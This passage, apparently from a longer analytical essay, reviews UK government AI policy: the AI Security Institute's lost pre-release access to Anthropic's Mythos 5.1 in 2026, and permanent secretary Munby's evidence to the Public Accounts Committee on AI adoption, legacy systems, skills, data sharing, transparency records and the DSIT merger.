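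Access then broke down when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. Citing the Financial Times, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this the first time a company had kept a major model from the Institute before launch. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* limits the claim to Anthropic's models. The narrower claim is safer because the public knows little about what companies shared in 2024. The decision, which Anthropic did not publicly explain, caused fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

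Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until the US had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan then said the Institute would keep its early access, Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

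Clifford had warned in 2023 that companies could withdraw, but he had not mentioned that a government might ask them to. The United States was one of the countries behind the testing agreement. Under Kyle's plan to put the Institute into statute, Parliament could have given it a right to demand access to models. Even then, an American company might have had to choose between obeying a British law and complying with a request from its own government. Munby had made no promises to Parliament about access, so the episode casts doubt on Donelan's confidence in the voluntary agreement but not on anything Munby said.

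## AI inside government: her evidence to the Public Accounts Committee

On 30 January 2025, Munby answered questions about how public bodies used AI in their own work. The session barely covered the risks of frontier models. Near the end, Luke Charters, a Labour MP, asked each witness for one sentence on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had just surprised the industry. Munby replied that the opportunity was "even bigger than we thought".

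The committee was following up the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which did not cover the regulation of AI in the wider economy. In autumn 2023 the auditors surveyed 89 bodies, including the main departments and most of the larger arm's-length bodies, and 87 replied. They also interviewed officials and examined case studies. They defined AI as systems that learn from data and did not count simple automation, spam filters or civil servants' own use of public chatbots.

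Of the 87 bodies, 32 (37%) had AI tools in full use, 74 in total. Another 32 were piloting or planning tools, and 23 were doing neither. 21% had an AI strategy. When the auditors asked about barriers, 70% of bodies named skills, 70% funding and 62% poor data (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*). The bodies were assessing themselves, more than a year before the hearing, so their answers are probably a better guide to what was holding the government back than to how much AI it was using by 2025.

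The auditors' main criticism was that nobody was clearly in charge. DSIT and the Cabinet Office both had responsibilities for AI, but did not specify in their draft public sector strategy which of them was responsible for it. The Cabinet Office's digital team had estimated that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine enough to automate, but had not worked out whether this was feasible or what it would cost.

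### Old systems and missing staff

Munby mainly argued that the government could not fix AI separately from the rest of its technology. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she said that without the right talent, procurement and funding, "it does not matter how much you do on making some AI". For instance, a hospital that keeps its appointments on paper has no data to train a model to predict which patients will miss appointments.

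Charters also said that his partner was booking maternity appointments with an NHS service that still used paper wheels, and that other parts of the NHS still used fax machines. He asked whether his constituents could be confident that such an organisation could adopt AI. Munby said the question was best put to the NHS, but that there was "a long way to go". She said AI could occasionally let an organisation skip a step. For example, a chatbot could help people find their way around the government's website, which had grown to 700,000 pages, before anyone had tidied it up.

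David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, supplied most of the figures. Departments had identified 72 systems as "red rated", meaning they were very likely to fail and would do great harm if they did. About 51 had repair plans when his team last counted. But the number of red-rated systems had gone up, because others had aged into the category faster than departments replaced them. Knott admitted that his team had helped to describe the problem but not to solve it. It had also failed to check whether departments spent their repair money on repairs. He blamed the way the government funded technology, because the money stopped when a project ended, even though the system might run for decades.

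Knott also said that digital and data specialists made up about 5.4% of the civil service, against a target of 6% for 2025. He thought the target was too low, because comparable private organisations had between 8% and 12%. He also thought too few of the government's specialists were engineers or data scientists.

Clifton-Brown, the committee's chair, asked how the government could fill about 4,000 digital vacancies when it paid technical architects £30,000 a year less than private companies. Munby did not dismiss pay, but she thought recruitment worked where specialists felt respected and could see their work reach the public, and failed where policy officials ignored them. Her view is plausible, but she offered no figures to support it, and DSIT's own review had found that about half of the digital and data posts advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

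Mian, her successor, later described a different obstacle. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), dated 11 May, he wrote that central limits on headcount and pay might prevent departments from hiring permanent digital staff even when they had the need and the money. They could end up relying on contractors instead, and neither higher salaries nor more rewarding work would solve that.

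### Different speeds, fewer tools

Charters worried that departments would diverge in how they adopted AI. Munby said that they did not all have to adopt it at the same pace, because some had more to gain or were better prepared. She wanted departments to be consistent in leadership, governance and training, and to have systems that could exchange data. The main exception was Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants that DSIT expected to promote across the whole service (Dunton, 2025, *Departments 'can go at own pace' with AI adoption, perm sec says*).

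The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had praised its generative AI trials in its annual report, but later scrapped A-cubed, a tool meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work. Charters asked whether there was too much early hype. Munby said that she did not know the details, but that closing a pilot was not a failure in itself: "If all of our pilots were scaled, they were not pilots." She admitted that the government, like everyone else, sometimes used AI for its own sake, and said she would personally like it to do fewer things at larger scale.

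This is one of the few opinions in her evidence that she marked as her own, and it was a sensible one. Many local authorities, for example, were separately buying software to record case conversations in formats set by law. DSIT's Incubator for AI, a team that builds tools for the public sector, had a minute-taking tool called Minute that might work for all of them. Munby said her officials had not yet established whether it would.

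Closing pilots only helps if other departments find out why they failed. Knott described published guidance, a network of about 1,000 practitioners and a policy of developing tools in the open. These help people who look for advice, but they do not require departments to report unsuccessful trials. The Public Accounts Committee later concluded that DSIT had no systematic way of collecting lessons from pilots.

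Munby also wanted stricter controls on risky uses of AI. Departments already needed central approval for large technology projects, and she said that officials now looked specifically for high-risk AI, such as tools that come close to making decisions about people. This gives the centre real power, because it can withhold approval. But the control applies only to new spending above a threshold, so it might not cover tools that are already in use or cost less than the threshold.

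### Who bears the risk of sharing data

Clive Betts, a Labour MP from Sheffield, described a hospital where AI had made the examination of heart images ten times more productive, while staff next door refused to send patients electronic messages because they thought it would breach confidentiality. He asked Munby how the government could change that culture.

She said it was "not just an abstract culture problem" and gave an example from central government. A department that shares its data takes on the legal risk, while the department that uses the data gets the benefit. A department may therefore be acting rationally when it refuses to share, even if the public loses.

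Suppose a department's benefit records could help a council find pensioners missing out on help with heating. Sharing them would be worth £5 million to the public, and the expected cost of a leak or legal challenge is £1 million, so the public would gain £4 million overall. But the department that holds the records would bear the £1 million risk and receive none of the benefit, so it would refuse, even if the benefit were £50 million.

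Her diagnosis explains why conscientious officials can block useful projects, but her remedy was weaker. She said that the government had to think more about the public's collective interest, but a department that does so still faces the same legal risk. She also listed practical measures: officials had identified 191 important datasets and put 120 of them into a trial marketplace, ministers planned a national data library, and a Bill would standardise health data. These measures make sharing easier, but the department that shares the data still bears the legal risk. To shift that risk, the government could make the user legally responsible for what happens to the data, or have a minister order the transfer and answer for it.

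Some reluctance to share data also protects the public. Anna Dixon, another Labour MP, mentioned public fears about the NHS giving large amounts of personal data to the American company Palantir. Munby agreed that sharing had to be lawful and fair, and did not want to suggest that "everybody should just get into data sharing". In its report, the committee repeated her call for a change of culture but left out her more useful explanation of the incentives.

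### Thirty-three records

Charters had been looking at the government's algorithmic transparency records, which describe tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. DSIT had announced in February 2024 that departments would have to publish them. In the auditors' survey a few months earlier, only eight of the 32 bodies using AI said they always or usually met the standard for these records, and 12 said they never did.

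Charters had found 33 records, although the government had hundreds of AI contracts, and said this was not transparent enough. Munby replied, "You are absolutely right. We need to get more out." She expected about 20 more records in February and many more during the year, and said the pace had increased.

The comparison with contracts is rough. A contract for software that takes minutes at internal meetings needs no record, and a department may build a tool without a contract. A better test would compare the number of records with the number of tools that should have one, but nobody at the hearing gave that second number.

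The increase was also less impressive than it sounded. There had been seven records in March 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. Ten of the 26 added since then, which brought the total to 33, came from local authorities that were outside the compulsory scheme and had published them voluntarily two days before the hearing.

Munby was more guarded about an AI tool that the DWP used to handle "white mail", the letters that benefit claimants send in, which can contain sensitive details about their health. Charters asked whether AI tools had access to that information. She referred him to the DWP's permanent secretary, but said that both departments wanted the tool to have a record under the transparency standard (ATRS). When he asked her to agree that there had not been enough transparency, she answered "It is coming on to the ATRS".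 He repeated the question, and she said that the tool was not there yet but was coming. He took her answer as a yes.

She had confirmed the fact without accepting the criticism. She reasonably left questions about claimants' data to the department that held it. But she could have told Charters whether the DWP had fallen short of the transparency standard, because the standard belonged to DSIT and she had just said that every record should be public.

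Dixon raised the more serious consequence that claimants who lose a benefit because of an algorithm can hardly challenge the decision if they do not know how the tool works. Munby pointed to new rights of redress in the Data (Use and Access) Bill and to guidance that public bodies should tell people when AI has written them a letter. She said the government had to be "demonstrably trustworthy", or distrust would delay its plans.

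Publication continued after the hearing. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, put the total at over 70, more than twice what Charters had found. But in November Ian Murray (2025), who had taken over answering such questions, put it at over 36 in *Public Sector*. He was discussing departments and arm's-length bodies, so he may have left out councils and other voluntary publishers, or he may have used an old figure. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March. Neither minister said how many tools that covered, so their totals don't show how close the government was to keeping its promise.

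### What the committee concluded

In its March 2025 report, the Public Accounts Committee agreed with much of Munby's assessment. It said that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk, and that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. It also criticised the government's procurement and doubted that the government's plans would close the skills gap when earlier ones had failed. The committee welcomed the merger of the digital teams but was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough influence over other departments.

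The committee wrote that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems lacked funding for repairs, which differs from the evidence. Knott had said that about 51 had plans, which leaves about 21 without one. A system can have a plan but no money, so the number without funding could have been higher.

In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published that June, the government accepted all of the committee's recommendations. One began at the hearing, when Clifton-Brown suggested that organisations should describe their progress on digital services and AI in their annual reports, and Munby answered "Hear, hear". She left in July, so Mian had to explain the delays.

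He set out new dates in a letter of 18 May 2026, which the Public Accounts Committee published three days later.

| Commitment | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost, and the cost of not replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for repairs | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Explain how the government will buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
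| Explain how reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | Sent on 11 May 2026 |
| Put digital and AI progress in annual reports | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Consider placing senior digital and procurement experts in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Mian said that finding staff for some of this work had taken time and that the organisations responsible had been restructured. There was some progress on procurement, as 598 suppliers could now compete for AI contracts through a central purchasing system, and about 85% of them were small or medium-sized. These figures don't show which suppliers won contracts.

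The delay in measuring costs matters because Knott had told MPs that the government could not repair everything and would have to use data to choose what to fix. In May 2026, sixteen months after the hearing, it still lacked the data to do this. DSIT explained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that it could not produce a prioritised list of old systems for the whole government because its data dated from 2024 and was incomplete, and because the severity ratings were a poor guide to which systems caused the most inefficiency.

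In a letter of March 2026 on UK Parliament's website, Clifton-Brown called the government's new digital roadmap "short on detail" about how and when it would raise productivity. In June he asked for more information about skills. Mian replied on 14 July, in a letter also on the website, that the government wanted digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, compared with about 5% now. Knott had given a figure of 5.4% eighteen months earlier. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but they show no sign of growth. Mian also said the government had no clear forecasts of how many AI specialists it would need.

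### One department for AI

Labour moved three digital units from the Cabinet Office to DSIT: the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital strategy; the Incubator for AI; and the Government Digital Service. In January 2025 DSIT merged them into an enlarged Government Digital Service. Munby told MPs that this had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the auditors' complaint about confused responsibilities.

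She also argued that AI policy and the government's own technology belonged together. Public bodies and companies face many of the same questions about fairness, transparency and security, so what the government learns from its own systems can help it advise industry. DSIT was already turning some of its internal work on AI security into a voluntary commitment for companies. The government is also an enormous customer, and buying badly could hold back the British AI companies DSIT was trying to support. She also saw an advantage in having "one throat to choke" because AI expertise was scarce and the technology was moving quickly.

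But she acknowledged that "you also lose something" in any reorganisation. The Cabinet Office was still responsible for civil service reform, so she and Little, its permanent secretary, had to work closely to keep the digital teams connected to it.

Spending controls provide some evidence for her view. By June 2025 the officials who approved large AI projects were also checking whether departments had met the transparency standard. The controls had come from the Cabinet Office and DSIT had led on the standard, so the merger put the standard and a means of enforcing it in one organisation. The two departments could have agreed to run these checks without merging, but the auditors had found that they coordinated their work on AI poorly.

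The merger did not give DSIT control over other departments, however. In his letter of 11 May 2026, Mian wrote that the Government Digital Service set standards and checked compliance, but did not decide whom departments hired or what they paid. Earlier, when Clifton-Brown asked Munby how she would influence large departments, she said that in her experience "really clear political sponsorship" made such work effective, and that the prime minister and several senior ministers were then providing it.

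The move was also slow. Ministers announced it in July 2024 and took charge of the teams through DSIT that September. Little told the committee that the budgets would follow in April 2025 and the staff in June, and that moving the underlying technology would be the hardest part. The transfer came early in the programme of the Incubator for AI, which had estimated that it needed £101 million over the five years to 2028–29.

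In summer 2026, about a year after the staff were due to arrive, a new government abolished DSIT and moved the digital teams to the culture department. The AI minister's move to the Cabinet Office suggests that AI policy and the government's digital teams were once again in different departments. A year was hardly long enough to test whether Munby was right about the benefits of uniting them, but separating them brings back the coordination problem that the National Audit Office had identified in 2024. The digital teams also had to move a second time before most of the work promised to the committee was finished.
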